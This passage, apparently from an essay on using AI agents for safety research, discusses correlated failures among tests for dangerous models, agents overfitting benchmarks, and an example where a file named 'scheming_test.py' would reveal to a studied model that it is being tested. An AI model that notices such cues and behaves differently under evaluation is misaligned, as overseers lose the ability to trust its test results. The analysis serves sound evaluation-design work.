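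One such judgement is how to combine evidence. Suppose that each of five tests has a 10 per cent chance of missing a dangerous model. If the tests fail independently, all five will miss it once in 100,000 cases. If they share a flaw and fail together, they will miss it once in ten. Even if each test is sound on its own, wrongly assuming that they are independent would understate the risk by a factor of 10,000. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to make this problem worse, because copies of one model share its blind spots and can produce more studies than people can read. Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under study that it is being tested.

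Whether agents reduce neglect therefore depends mostly on how people use the time they save. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model gives some reason for optimism. If agents make benchmark gains easier, a researcher will earn less credit for them and should shift her effort toward work that nobody measures. But she could also supervise twenty agents and publish more benchmark papers than before. Funders and companies are also tempted to favor measurable work, because agents can do scored safety research for $4 an hour, which is cheap compared with a theorist's salary.

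Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't overfit, which will take a good deal of human labour. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests, so each new problem needs several independent tests. Building these is useful, but it resembles the data work that practitioners used to avoid much more than the vague and risky questions that automation was supposed to free people to study.
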